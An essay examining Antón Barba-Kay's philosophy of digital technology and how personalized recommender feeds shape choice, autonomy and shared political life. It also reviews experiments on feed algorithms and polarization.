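# Antón Barba-Kay on personalization, choice and the algorithmic curation of experience

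## Barba-Kay's account of digital technology

Antón Barba-Kay is an American philosopher who writes about technology and culture. In *A Web of Our Own Making* (Cambridge University Press, 2023), he tries to explain what the internet is and what it does to the people who use it. He argues that digital technology satisfies people's wishes so readily that it changes what they wish for, mostly without their noticing. This argument applies directly to personalization, the use of data about each user to choose what that user sees. Video apps, search engines and online shops all personalize, and the usual defence is that people get what they want. If Barba-Kay is right, that defence is incomplete, because the technology also helps shape what people want.

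Barba-Kay received his doctorate from the University of Chicago in 2013 and taught philosophy at the Catholic University of America until 2022, according to the Institute for Human Ecology. When the book came out, he held the humanities chair at Deep Springs College, a very small liberal arts college on a cattle ranch. Georgetown Law now lists that chair as a former post. He is a Distinguished Fellow at its Center on Privacy & Technology and a Senior Fellow at the Institute for Practical Ethics at UC San Diego. His scholarly work is on nineteenth-century German philosophy, and the book is also philosophy. Salvo's review, *Caught in a Web*, notes that he draws on psychology and social science without trying to solve a problem in either. He interprets an experience most readers share, and they have to judge his interpretation largely by whether it fits that experience.

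Barba-Kay uses "digital technology" to mean the internet and the devices connected to it, taken as one thing. The first two chapters of his book place it within the history of media and a general theory of technology. The third chapter is about politics, and the fourth is about how people understand thinking and reality. The book ends with an email from an imaginary Silicon Valley executive, who berates Barba-Kay for his backwardness and offers him a job.

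### Measurement and medium

In *This Changes Everything (So What?)*, the book's introduction, Barba-Kay starts from two observations. The first is that digital technology, as a tool, does nothing in particular. A wheel or a steam engine performs a definite physical task, but a phone does not, so its uses have no obvious limit. The second is that digital technology attracts people socially because it connects them with one another and responds to them. Data links these two aspects. A device responds to its user with information, and it can then measure the user's response. Barba-Kay calls this a "synthesis of measurement with medium" and regards it as the most distinctive thing about digital technology.

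Older devices mostly kept measurement and communication apart. A thermometer measures temperature but doesn't carry messages between people. A printed newspaper carries news and argument but cannot register which column a reader finished, so publishers had to learn about their readers from sales figures and letters. On a phone, the tap that opens an article also records which reader opened it.

A video feed is an ordinary example. It relies on a recommender system, which is software that selects and ranks items for a user, usually by predicting how the user will respond. Often the system predicts engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks, watch time and shares. Suppose someone opens a video app to find out how to sharpen a kitchen knife.

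1. The app shows a ranked list, and she picks a video. The app records the click and a good deal besides. In a passage that The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical website, quotes in its review, Barba-Kay mentions "in what order, how often, and how long I spend on each page".
2. The recommender system compares her record with those of other users and predicts what she will watch next. People who finish videos about knives may also finish videos about swordsmiths, so a swordsmith goes to the top of her list.
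3. She chooses again. The choice is hers, but the software drew up the menu, and her choice goes into the record from which it will draw up the next one.
4. Meanwhile the company works on the app itself. It shows two versions of a feature to different groups of users and keeps the one that produces more engagement, a method known as A/B testing. *Attention is all they need* (2024) describes the result as a repeating cycle: people take part, the platform extracts data and tunes its design, and people take part again.
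5. Some weeks later the app opens on swordsmiths, and she has come to think of herself as a person who is interested in swords.

The last step matters most philosophically because it is a claim about a person, while the earlier steps describe engineering. In another passage that The Gospel Coalition quotes, Barba-Kay writes that digital technology captivates our intentions "by seeming to answer to them" and then leads us "to reread our own intentions in the terms offered to us". The viewer's record cannot show whether this happened to her, because it could look the same if she had always been disposed to like swords and the app merely found this out.

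Barba-Kay replies, in effect, that the more our digital choices seem purely to reflect our preferences, the stronger the indication that we no longer see how those choices are reshaping them. This inference is too quick, because a feed would feel effortless whether it was very good at shaping tastes or very good at reading them. The passage works better as a warning that a user's feeling of having chosen freely is poor evidence that her preferences have stayed the same.

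### Natural technology

Barba-Kay calls a technology that works in this way "natural technology". In short, it is a technology so intuitive that users stop noticing how it directs their attention. The term sounds contradictory, since nature is what people find, not what they make. In a review of *A Web of Our Own Making*, Matthew Stripling separates six things that Barba-Kay means by the term.

Digital technology is immediate. Its interface needs no explanation, and even toddlers can work it. It also seems to extend the will directly, since one click can send an email, buy groceries or launch a missile. And it hides its material conditions, so nothing prompts someone tapping a smooth screen to think about the towers, fibre optic cables and satellites that make the tap work.

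Stripling's fourth sense is that companies measure, analyse and store what people say and look at online, which makes each user both a customer and a product. The companies can then anticipate what users want and cater to it while shaping it to their own purposes. The fifth sense is that digital technology works on the mind, changing people's perception of the world more than the world itself. It gives an illusion of total control because everything on the screen is there to be looked at and manipulated.

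In the sixth sense, people come to treat digital technology as the model of neutral, objective thought. The Gospel Coalition gives an example from American football. Most coaches do not fully understand why the statistical analysis favors a risky play, but if the play fails they can blame the analysis. The decision no longer looks like a judgment, although it still rests on the judgment of the people who built the statistical model.

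In the first chapter, *Left to Our Own Devices*, Barba-Kay contrasts digital technology with literacy. Reading is a "hard-earned and laborious achievement" that takes a child years, and someone who has not put in those years can get nothing from a page of print. Digital technology requires no comparable apprenticeship, because it engages attention as such. People who have struggled to learn a skill know that it is artificial and can remember being without it, but a child who has swiped at screens since before she could talk has no such memory. Barba-Kay also holds that every medium embodies incentives that favour certain kinds of content, so people who take up a medium without effort will learn from it what is worth communicating, and therefore what is worth knowing, before they have thought to ask.

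Barba-Kay argues that digital technology differs from earlier technologies in kind. "Our largest problems are all problems in kind," he writes, as quoted in Merion West's review, meaning that they belong to the structure of the technology and do not come from using it too much. The six senses support this unevenly. An electric light switch is immediate, extends the will at a touch and hides the power station behind the wall, yet nobody supposes that light switches have remade human desire. But a light switch collects no data about the person who presses it. The argument for a difference in kind therefore rests mainly on data collection and on the range of things that people now do through a single device. A review published by Atla, an association of theological libraries, makes a related complaint that more footnotes would have helped to clarify how Barba-Kay uses certain terms and how he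 gets from one step to the next.

In *Led by Our Own Lights*, the second chapter, Barba-Kay argues that technological progress is not inevitable and that technology is not a force acting on people from outside. Each new tool does, however, change what people regard as possible and as necessary. Stripling gives the example of the car, which people invented to make travel easier and which then reorganized cities until life without it became hard to imagine. In Barba-Kay's view, technology feels like an independent force only because discoveries come faster than societies can adapt to them. He calls the time it takes to make a watershed discovery "technological time", and the time a society takes to settle how it will live with the discovery "normal time", where "normal" refers to norms. As technological time keeps accelerating relative to normal time, people feel permanently estranged from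 their own tools.

This makes the book less fatalistic than some readers suppose, including Salvo, who sums up its thesis as the view that digital technology is bad and nothing can be done about it. In a passage from the introduction quoted in a 2024 review in the magazine *The Point*, Barba-Kay's advice is to stop if you have started, not to start if you haven't, and if you can do neither, to "keep trying to think what you are doing". This is not much of a programme, but it assumes that people can refuse. His later essay *Attention Stuffed*, published in the magazine *Dissent* in 2025, goes a little further. According to its subheading, the future depends on "our capacity to make digital technology more boring".

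### The mirror

The reviewer for The Point observes that the image of a mirror runs through the whole book. A phone shows its owner the world as she would like it, obedient and free of friction, while appearing to show her the world as it is. Like any good mirror, it draws no attention to its own surface. Barba-Kay writes that "the digital's trick" is to show us everything we wish "while erasing its own tangible presence and effects". Apple described much the same thing as a goal when it introduced the iPad 3, declaring that "technology is at its very best when it's invisible" (quoted by The Gospel Coalition).

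In *Clicks of Desire*, a 2023 review in *The New Atlantis*, Tara Isabella Burton raises the obvious counterargument that the internet holds an enormous amount of information unrelated to anyone's wishes, such as the life cycle of the fruit fly or the fifty-sixth digit of pi. On Burton's reading, Barba-Kay answers that such information reaches us only because we wished to look for it, and that we find it convincing because it suits a story we already want to tell. The first claim is plausible, since search engines even finish our questions for us, or, as Barba-Kay puts it, "put your own words in your mouth". But the second does not follow, because a person may choose to look up her symptoms and get an answer that she very much did not want. The mirror metaphor fits a feed, which chooses the subject as well as the answer, better than it fits an encyclopedia.

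Even for a feed, the comparison to a mirror needs qualifying. A glass mirror reflects whatever is in front of it, whereas a feed selects what to show, and the company that runs it has an interest in the selection. Barba-Kay recognizes this. In a line that The Gospel Coalition quotes, he writes that we do the driving, but somebody else has "minutely and thoroughly planned" the roads so that we will part with our time and money along the way. The mirror therefore describes how a feed appears to its user rather than how it works, and much of the danger that Barba-Kay sees comes from the difference between the two.

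### Whether human nature gives way

The reviewer for The Point, a friendly critic who knows Barba-Kay and has taught at Deep Springs as a visiting professor, doubts the book's central theory. The reviewer argues that Barba-Kay, like Martin Heidegger in his essay on technology, may underestimate the "staying power" of nature, since people do not simply become what their devices make of them. The review cites an Apple commercial for the iPad Pro that caused such widespread horror that the company apologized. The reviewer would prefer to call digital technology neither natural nor unnatural, because calling it natural concedes too much to the executive in the last chapter, who would be delighted to hear that his products are part of nature.

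The commercial is weak evidence, since people who hate an advertisement may go on using the product. The reviewer's own experience at Deep Springs is more interesting. The student body had banned the internet during both of the reviewer's stays, and the valley has no cell service. The reviewer stopped feeling drawn to the phone there, but would sometimes reach into a pocket without knowing what for. The habit remained after it had stopped being useful, but the reviewer could now recognize it as a habit, which a natural technology is supposed to prevent.

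Part of the disagreement is about human nature. Barba-Kay denies, in the second chapter, that technology is external to our nature or to who we "really" are, so he doesn't think giving up the phone would restore an untouched self. But he also calls the digital revolution "a basically dehumanizing force", which makes sense only if people have something human to lose. Burton reads the book as suggesting that whatever makes us human also lets us tell the simulacrum from the real, and want the real. Barba-Kay seems to need at least that much of the permanent human nature that his critic defends.

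The reviewer does not press the objection and admits to being "unable to deny its practical force". A permanent human nature is compatible with a life dominated by the phone. People who have let their phones become their way of life could still live differently, but the reviewer concedes that knowing this may be worth little or nothing to them.

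## How personalization changes choice and freedom

Barba-Kay uses an argument about choice to answer the claim that personalization gives people what they want. The outline below is rough. The quoted words are his, but the order and connecting logic are a reconstruction.

1. Digital devices answer our wishes at once and with little effort. In an earlier essay for The Point, Barba-Kay calls "frictionless immediacy" the consummate value of online experience, and includes in it the perception "that I can exercise my will".
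2. Living with such devices teaches us to treat choice itself as the highest good. Digital technology "trains our view of what is most worth doing", he writes, and its lesson is that "the ultimate good for us is being empowered to choose". Both phrases appear in The European Conservative's *The Digital Apocalypse Is Here*, a review of the book.
3. Whatever we did not choose then looks like an obstacle. In a post about the book for the Page 99 Test blog, Barba-Kay (2023) wrote that tradition, convention and custom all look merely "constructed" or "arbitrary" through a digital lens. "Obstacle" is a reconstruction, and slightly stronger than his own words.
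4. But the service that satisfies our wishes also helps to form them. Barba-Kay writes that in holding choice to be the good "we are in turn recreating ourselves in various ways". Applying this to personalized feeds is partly reconstruction, though he comes close to it when he says that we reread our intentions in the terms a device offers.
5. So the fact that someone gets more of what she chooses does not show that she is freer. This conclusion is wholly a reconstruction.

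Barba-Kay's argument is weakest where it moves from valuing choice to resenting what we did not choose. A woman may value choice highly and still look after a father she did not choose, without thinking of him as an obstacle. Barba-Kay grants in his essay for The Point that parents, neighbours and classmates are still the most vivid markers of who we are. His claim is more plausible if it means that she starts to see caring for her father as something she has opted for and could stop doing.

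It is also doubtful that digital technology taught people to think this way. Markets, elections and religious freedom had made individual choice central to Western life long before digital technology. The internet may have strengthened an existing ideal, a smaller claim than Barba-Kay's but still a significant one.

### Frictionlessness, obedience and perfection

In *Realities of Our Own Contrivance*, Barba-Kay (2023) writes in the summary of the book's fourth chapter that the ideals of frictionlessness, obedience and perfection underlie our uses of digital technology and continue to shape our goals as we pursue them online.

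Friction is the effort or resistance that a device removes from an activity. The ideal of frictionlessness is that nothing should stand between a wish and its satisfaction. It applies to dealings with other people as well as to chores like queuing at the bank. Barba-Kay observes in The Point that our online lives give us somewhere to retreat from "the inevitable frictions of offline relationships".

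Obedience is a stronger demand than frictionlessness. It is the ideal that devices, and whatever we meet through them, should do what we want. An empty motorway is nearly frictionless, but it doesn't obey the driver. In a passage that Salvo quotes, Barba-Kay describes the personality we meet on our screens as a "someone" who knows us better than we know ourselves but "whose sole business is to be at your flattering disposal". He sees the habit of deferring to data as a disguised form of the same wish, which he calls "a desire to obey ourselves writ large". For example, a person who walks round the kitchen late at night to reach her step target is obeying a number that a designer picked and she accepted.

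Barba-Kay thinks the effort to perfect digital technology changes what people aim at. In his view, we are building a model of "our perfect self", as The Point quotes him, and we come to resemble it. Public Discourse's review of his book describes how this happens in everyday life. Devices record people's steps, sleep and calories and compare them with averages and maximums, until people equate the good life with the efficient life and no longer see a noble or contemplative life as an alternative.

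### Search, and the walk to work

Barba-Kay uses search as an example of a service that may help form the wish it serves. Burton recounts in The New Atlantis that Google's design moved from ranking pages toward responding to the individual. The search box now suggests an ending to a query "before you've had to go to the trouble of completing the thought".

Suppose a man who is unhappy at work types "should I quit" into a search box. It suggests quitting without notice, quitting before finding another job, and quitting coffee. He picks the first because it is close enough, and spends the evening reading about notice periods. His vague unease has become a definite practical question, when he might otherwise have gone on to ask why he was unhappy.

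This works because his wish was vague. Someone who wants the library's opening hours loses nothing when the software finishes her typing, and she will notice if it finishes wrongly. But vague wishes may be common. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) cites psychological research suggesting that people construct some preferences only when prompted to state them. Brown imagines a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents, and who discovers that she wants to paint only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer. The colleague helped to form her desire, but she is no less free for it. Outside influence alone therefore doesn't make a wish suspect, and Barba-Kay needs to show that something is wrong with the kind of influence a search box or a feed has.

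Barba-Kay also uses the example of the car to argue that a new option changes the options people already had. Anyone who owns a car can still walk to work. But in the passage that Salvo quotes, driving soon becomes "what is done", and anyone who still walks must choose the hard way again every day, "with cussed stoicism". On a standard view in economics, by contrast, an extra option cannot harm a rational person, because she can ignore it.

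Before cars, walking to work took effort but no resolve. Someone with a car outside the door has to decide each morning whether to walk. If she has a one in fifty chance of giving in on any given day, she will still walk on an average of 245 of the year's 250 working days, but the chance that she walks on all of them is under 1 percent. Barba-Kay's more important point is that the car changes her reasons for walking. When there was no alternative, the effort needed no justification. Now she can't tell herself that she has to walk, because "it's just up to you" and "there's no shame in giving up".

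Other people's choices add to the difficulty. For example, when a town is reorganized around cars, people who walk have farther to go. In *It's not just the cats*, Berjon uses the term "vaporware freedoms" for rights that people have on paper but can't use because of how their world is designed. Barba-Kay describes a similar effect in his Page 99 post, where video calls keep grandparents in touch with their grandchildren and so make it easier for the family to live far apart.

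Barba-Kay concludes that "once friction becomes optional, it is no longer a living option". This is too strong. People bake bread, run marathons and climb mountains that have a cable car, and many of them value the effort more because they chose it. Barba-Kay anticipates part of this reply when he says that offline friction has become something we must actively prefer, "a salutary attentional spinach". The reviewer for The Point admits to going running to get offline and then uploading the run to Strava, an exercise app. Baking bread has become a hobby since 1700, but a hobby may be better than a necessity, and few people would like to go back to washing sheets by hand. The car example shows that a new option can change an old one, but whether the change is a loss depends on the activity.

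Choosing is one of the efforts that personalization makes optional. Someone who used to take an album down from a shelf can now press play and let the app choose what comes next. She can still pick every record herself, but, like walking to work, it is no longer necessary.

### Encounters

Barba-Kay also describes what people stand to lose. The European Conservative quotes him as writing that "our most vivid experiences of delight are encounters rather than choices", meaning contact with the world that is not merely up to us. He says we discover ourselves to be "real and at stake" in our relationship with what exceeds us. A phone seems to offer such contact but seldom provides it. He writes of reaching for his own phone, "I'm only ever waiting for it to be you," but each time he finds only himself again.

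If this is right, freedom must include the ability to respond to things that aren't tailored to our preferences, and to change in response, as well as having many options and easily getting what we want. Suppose a girl's aunt drags her to the opera, and she loves it for the rest of her life. She did not choose to go, but her love of opera is as much her own as anything she has chosen from a list of options. Burton finds a similar idea in the book's treatment of love, which opens a person to someone else. The explicit account of freedom given here is a reconstruction.

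One difficulty with this view is that illness and cruel parents are unchosen too, so many of our most vivid miseries are also encounters. Barba-Kay, who has lived in an isolated community of about forty people, says it is wonderful to belong but "terrible to feel at every moment under the scrutiny of knowing eyes". Burton likewise credits online life, at its best, with communities that free people from old hierarchies of birth.

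The other difficulty is that a feed can surprise people. *Beyond Algorethics* (2025) describes research on building serendipity and randomness into recommender systems, so that users meet things outside their usual range. Barba-Kay could answer that a surprise chosen because the user will probably like it is still based on her preferences, only less directly. That seems right about how the surprise is chosen, but perhaps not about how she experiences it. If the girl had first heard opera because an app played it, she might have loved it just as much.

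### The executive's case, and a better one

Barba-Kay gives the last word to the opposing side, a Silicon Valley executive. He offers no reply to the executive's email, though the reviewer for The Point imagines him answering "No".

The executive argues that people have never known what happiness is, but they do know that they want a deal on some nice stuff, a bit of amusement and attention, and to be no worse off than most of their neighbours. He says his industry supplies these things, makes people safer, healthier and more comfortable, and gives them more control over their lives. "Is this not the highest end?" he asks. He also accuses critics like Barba-Kay of hypocrisy for typing their complaints on new iMacs, but this proves little, since critics can be right about technology they use.

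Real executives make similar promises. *AI Is a Hall of Mirrors*, in The New Atlantis, quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that people will talk to the computer and get what they want, "for increasingly complex definitions of 'want'". Assistants are gaining the means to do this. *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, describes assistants that remember past conversations and draw on a user's email, photos and searches.

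Barba-Kay objects that the service helps to form people's wants. This objection applies to the claim that people get what they want, but not to the appeal to health and safety. A woman whose phone lets her call an ambulance is better off, regardless of what shaped her wishes. To answer the executive, Barba-Kay has to name something valuable that people lose even when their lives become safer and more comfortable.

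Philosophers often call what is at risk autonomy, or self-government, but they disagree about what it requires. Rydenfelt, Lehtiniemi and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Algorithms*, distinguish three accounts. Autonomy may mean freedom of choice, which requires real alternatives and no interference; authenticity, which means acting on desires that are in some sense one's own; or responsiveness to reasons, the ability to recognize good reasons and act on them. A personalized news app could help a reader choose by narrowing a thousand articles to a manageable number, but also feed a habit she dislikes. Rydenfelt and colleagues analysed 11 interviews with senior people in Finnish news media, mainly editors and technologists. The interviewees described personalization as helping autonomy in some respects and hindering it in others, sometimes within a single account. The interviews are evidence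 of what people introducing these systems expect, not of how the systems affect readers.

Brown develops the idea of authenticity, using a distinction from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Wanting to keep scrolling is a first-order desire. Wanting to be rid of that desire is a second-order desire, and Frankfurt holds that a person's will is her own when she acts on desires she endorses in this reflective way. Brown argues that current recommender systems frustrate second-order desires because they rely on behaviour that reveals little about them. Brown reproduces a simplified version of the scoring rule that a platform might use to rank posts:

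value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

Here P is an estimated probability, and dwell time is how long the user will look at the post. Suppose she would look at two posts for the same amount of time and neither incurs a penalty. One is an angry post that she has a 10 percent chance of liking, a 30 percent chance of commenting on and a 10 percent chance of sharing, which adds 0.1 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 2.0 to its score. The other is a thoughtful post, for which the chances are 40, 5 and 5 percent, which adds 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.5 = 1.05. The angry post ranks higher even if she has resolved to stop arguing with strangers, because the formula has no term for that resolution.

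Brown nevertheless thinks that recommendations can help people be themselves. We have always learned who we are partly from friends and relatives who know us well, and an unexpected suggestion from an app can also make someone question her identity. But the person needs to know why the app suggested it. The viewer whose app opened on swordsmiths may have learned only what people with similar records watch, and nothing about herself. Brown therefore wants users to be able to control recommender systems and understand their recommendations.

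*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes good influence from bad. Many outside influences change our views and leave our autonomy intact, and Socratic philosophy is the model for this. Rhetoric changes views for practical ends, whether or not this serves the pursuit of truth, and recommender systems automate much of it. The distinction supports Barba-Kay's argument, because the colleague's question let the lawyer find out something about herself, while a ranking formula built on likes and shares takes no account of whether she does.

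Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* also raises the concern that people learn to deliberate by deliberating, while recommender systems offer them ready-made options to choose from without first working out what they are looking for. The essay also points out that laws, schools and markets have always arranged people's choices, and that some limits prevent choice paralysis.

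If control and explanation would repair the damage, the problem lies with particular products, and Barba-Kay is wrong to locate it in digital technology as such. He could reply that a feed its user can adjust exactly to her liking does even more of what she wants, and so is an even better mirror. Both sides have a point, because they are worried about different things. A feed that followed someone's considered aims would protect her autonomy in Brown's sense, but might still never show her anything she had not, in some way, asked for. *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), a commentary on personalized AI advisors, partly supports Barba-Kay on political grounds. It argues that some civic burdens should not be personalized at all, and that personalization can recast structural injustices as challenges for individuals.

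### Does personalization replace choice?

Barba-Kay thinks digital technology gives choice too much importance. In *Digital Modernity*, Kieron O'Hara (2022) reviews the stories people tell about the digital age, which he says he does not endorse. One principle he draws from them is that personalization replaces choice, so that choice becomes unnecessary.

According to O'Hara, factories in the twentieth century made standard goods, and people expressed their individuality by choosing among them. With enough data, a company can instead fit the goods to the person, giving her what she would have chosen if she had had all the information the system has. O'Hara calls this the "subjunctive world", after the grammatical mood for things that have not happened. People still choose, but mainly from a short menu or a ranked list, and they seldom pick from the bottom of the list.

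Supporters of personalization say that people are happier with recommended items than with ones they pick themselves, and that good recommendations spare them weakness of will and the anxiety of endless options. O'Hara cites studies that support the first claim but also gives two reasons for caution. Recommendations can act as reference points and pull users' preferences toward them, and some systems may do well just by suggesting what is generally popular. High ratings therefore do not prove that a system identified what a person already wanted. The pull on preferences also modestly supports Barba-Kay's view that the service helps to form users' wishes.

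The phrase "would have chosen" also depends on an unstated philosophical commitment. Fisher (2025), in *Personalisation and the Libertarian Roots of Populism*, argues that personalization rests on the assumption that modern critical reflection has hidden people's authentic will. Brown and Frankfurt, by contrast, look for a person's own will in that reflection. A company that infers what someone really wants from her clicks has taken a side in this dispute, probably without noticing.

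Choice can be both the highest good and obsolete, because people can prize the feeling of choosing while software selects the options. Someone who taps a new video every few minutes may well feel in charge. But when an app plays the next song automatically, nobody is exercising a choice, so Barba-Kay's claim that we worship choice explains little about this case. His ideal of obedience fits better, though the app acts before its user has formed a wish for it to obey.

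### What "dehumanizing" means

Barba-Kay says the harm in all this is that we become less human. The reviewer for Public Discourse objects that he is not entitled to this claim, because he writes in the introduction that what we have identified as humanity "is variable" and that "there can be no neutral measure of what is good for us". On that view, technology can only turn one kind of person into another. The reviewer notes that Barba-Kay elsewhere speaks of "our dignity as human beings" and our "heart's desire", as if he believed in a fixed human nature.

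The lack of a neutral measure does not establish the objection, because a measure can exist without being neutral. Everyone who judges a translation brings a language and a taste, yet some translations are plainly bad. Variety does not rule out loss either. Languages differ enormously, but a person who loses the ability to speak has lost something important whichever language she spoke.

Barba-Kay could reply that human ways of life vary but all depend on a shared capacity to encounter what we did not choose and respond by asking what is worth wanting. A technology would be dehumanizing to the extent that it weakened this capacity. This reply is a reconstruction, but it fits his remark, quoted in The European Conservative, that if the present age has a lasting gift for us, it is to make the question of "what human beings are for" decisive.

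With this reply, Barba-Kay would have to qualify what he says about variability, because a capacity that every human life needs is a fixed human good, even if a thin one. He would also still have to answer the executive, who can admit that the capacity is valuable and ask how much comfort and safety people should give up to keep it.

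## Whether personalized feeds weaken a shared world

Politics is the part of life where people most obviously have to deal with others they did not choose. In *The Sound of Our Own Voice*, the third chapter of his book, Barba-Kay (2023) argues that digital technology is "at odds with political life as such". Personalized feeds are only one part of what he criticizes.

### Speech without a setting

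What a remark means depends on who makes it, to whom, and on what occasion. American Affairs' *The Web of Narcissus*, a 2025 review essay, explains Barba-Kay's argument through the classical idea of ethos, a speaker's credibility with her audience, which grows out of relationships and which she cannot produce on the spot. If a farmer tells a village meeting that the new bridge is a waste of money, his neighbours know that he owns land beside the old bridge, that he was right about the drains, and that they will see him again on Saturday. If he posts the same sentence online, it may reach thousands of people who know none of this. They can judge it only by its words, or by the kind of person who seems to write such words. Barba-Kay thinks that removing speech from its social circumstances creates "insoluble problems for the understanding and regulation of speech". A moderator deciding whether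 a post is a joke or a threat knows as little about its author as the other strangers do.

Barba-Kay also thinks that without a common setting, arguments about what to do turn into arguments about facts. In a passage that American Affairs quotes, he writes that "facts are our new values". For example, the question of how much risk to accept to keep schools open during an epidemic is about competing goods, and people who trust one another can compromise on it. Strangers find it more satisfying to dispute the infection figures, because the figures look objective and, since most people cannot check them, nobody has to answer for getting them wrong. Each side can then decide that the other is lying. This describes much of the argument over Covid-19, but some people, such as those who believed that the vaccines contained microchips, were simply mistaken about the facts.

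Barba-Kay argues similarly that a real community gives its members a setting in which they must "inescapably work out our differences about shared concerns". Online groups let people leave, or stay on their own terms. American Affairs compares a church with X (formerly Twitter). Someone who can't stand half the congregation will probably look for another church, but on X she can keep the half of the conversation she likes and block the rest. Barba-Kay believes that people speak warmly of online "community" only because the word reminds them of offline communities, whose features the internet cannot supply. He writes that political life needs "bonds and bounds", and that "where there is nowhere between here and everywhere, political speech cannot take place".

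That is too strong. American Affairs itself points to the group chat, in which a limited circle of friends or colleagues talk much as they would in a room. A chat for the residents of one building has both bonds and bounds, since they share a roof and a leak affects them whether or not they read the chat. Barba-Kay could answer that the chat depends on the building for its context, and that it may in time replace the residents' meetings. On the page of the chapter that he reproduced for the Page 99 Test, he says there is an "unstable distinction" between using the internet to supplement offline relationships and using it as a substitute for them. His claim would then be narrower and more defensible, that online speech works politically when it can draw on a setting that already exists. A feed of recommended posts does badly by this standard, because it brings together people who have no setting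 in common.

The rest of the chapter is more ambitious. Barba-Kay argues that digital communication pushes Western citizens toward either ethnic nationalism or a cosmopolitanism without borders. He calls digital democracy "democratic in name only", considers whether China's form of government suits the internet best, and traces much of Donald Trump's rhetoric as president to the demands of communicating online. Atla's reviewer complains that the chapter "seems like an outlier" whose ideas the other chapters hardly use, and suggests that it should perhaps have been a separate book. That is a fair criticism of the material on China and Trump, but less fair of the argument about context, which extends what Barba-Kay says about choice to politics, since someone who has come to see whatever she did not choose as an obstacle will have little patience with a town council.

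### The filter bubble

Most public worry about feeds is about their content, rather than the loss of a shared world. The fear is that people see too much that they agree with, so their opinions harden. On this view, the natural remedy is a more varied feed. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, distinguish two versions of this worry. In a filter bubble, a recommender system keeps offering material similar to what the user has already watched or read. In a rabbit hole, the material also becomes more extreme over time.

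A varied feed would do nothing about the problem Barba-Kay describes. Suppose an app shows a left-wing user as many right-wing posts as left-wing ones. She is not in a bubble, but the right-wing posts still come from strangers with whom she has nothing to settle, and she can scroll past them. American Affairs suggests that fears of echo chambers may be exaggerated, since it takes real diligence to keep disagreement out of a feed, but adds that people online never have to work through the disagreement they meet. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports that some large experiments that showed people more from the other party reduced polarization and others increased it. Missing context might explain the failures, but so might people's dislike of being contradicted.

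Personalization adds a further difficulty, though this step is a reconstruction that Barba-Kay does not spell out. A person who read a headline in the local paper could assume that her neighbours had seen it too, and start a conversation from there. With a personalized feed, she does not know what they have seen. *Challenges in archiving the personalized web* (Le Merrer, Penzo and colleagues, 2024) shows how quickly feeds diverge, using automated YouTube accounts that started with no history. Some accounts watched random videos from the home page, and about 97 percent of the videos YouTube recommended to them were not children's videos. Other accounts watched only children's videos, and within three videos most of their recommendations were for children too. The experiment shows how little behaviour it takes to separate two users, but showing children and adults different things is uncontroversial,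 and the experiment did not measure how far the feeds of two adults in the same street diverge.

### Experiments on feeds

Researchers have run several large experiments on whether feeds change political attitudes. Many measure affective polarization, or hostility toward the opposing party. A common method is a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth toward the other side from 0 to 100.

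During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one, which puts the newest posts first. A 2023 summary by IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University, reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. Researchers in the same collaboration with Meta, which owns both platforms, tested the filter bubble more directly by showing people less content from sources that shared their politics. This did not change attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*.

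Liu and colleagues tested for filter bubbles and rabbit holes on an imitation of YouTube that used recommendations copied from the real site. Their four studies, on gun control and the minimum wage, had 8,883 participants. In three of the studies, people answered questions about their opinions and came back a week later to watch up to five videos, choosing each new one from four suggestions. For some participants, three of the four suggestions took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for others, two did. In the remaining study, the researchers assigned people to sequences of videos that either stayed at the same level or grew more extreme. People watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to Penn's Computational Social Science Lab.

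The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had little effect on their opinions. The surveys were sensitive enough to detect some effects, since the opening video, which the researchers assigned at random, did affect political moderates. This is good evidence that a slanted set of recommendations does not radicalize most people in an evening. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from years of exposure, or on a small number of vulnerable people.

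Piccardi and colleagues tested whether hostile posts in particular make people dislike the other party. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and the researchers treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts lower in some people's feeds and added them to others' for seven days. Control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

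People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more were 2.48 degrees cooler, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79. The effects are small and the intervals only just exclude zero, but the effects are in opposite directions, as we would expect if hostile posts are the cause. However, cutting exposure by 91 percent changed people's feelings about as much as raising it by 23 percent, so it is unclear how the size of the effect depends on the amount of exposure.

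Piccardi and colleagues compare the effects to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The comparison helps show the size of the effects but could mislead about how long they last, since the rise in hostility has persisted and the researchers surveyed people the day after the experiment ended. Short surveys inside the feed found changes in anger and sadness, but the final survey did not. *Science* published the study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

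About three quarters of the participants reported that the extension had not affected their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. A feed can apparently change how people feel about their fellow citizens without their noticing that anyone has altered it, which fits Barba-Kay's idea of a natural technology.

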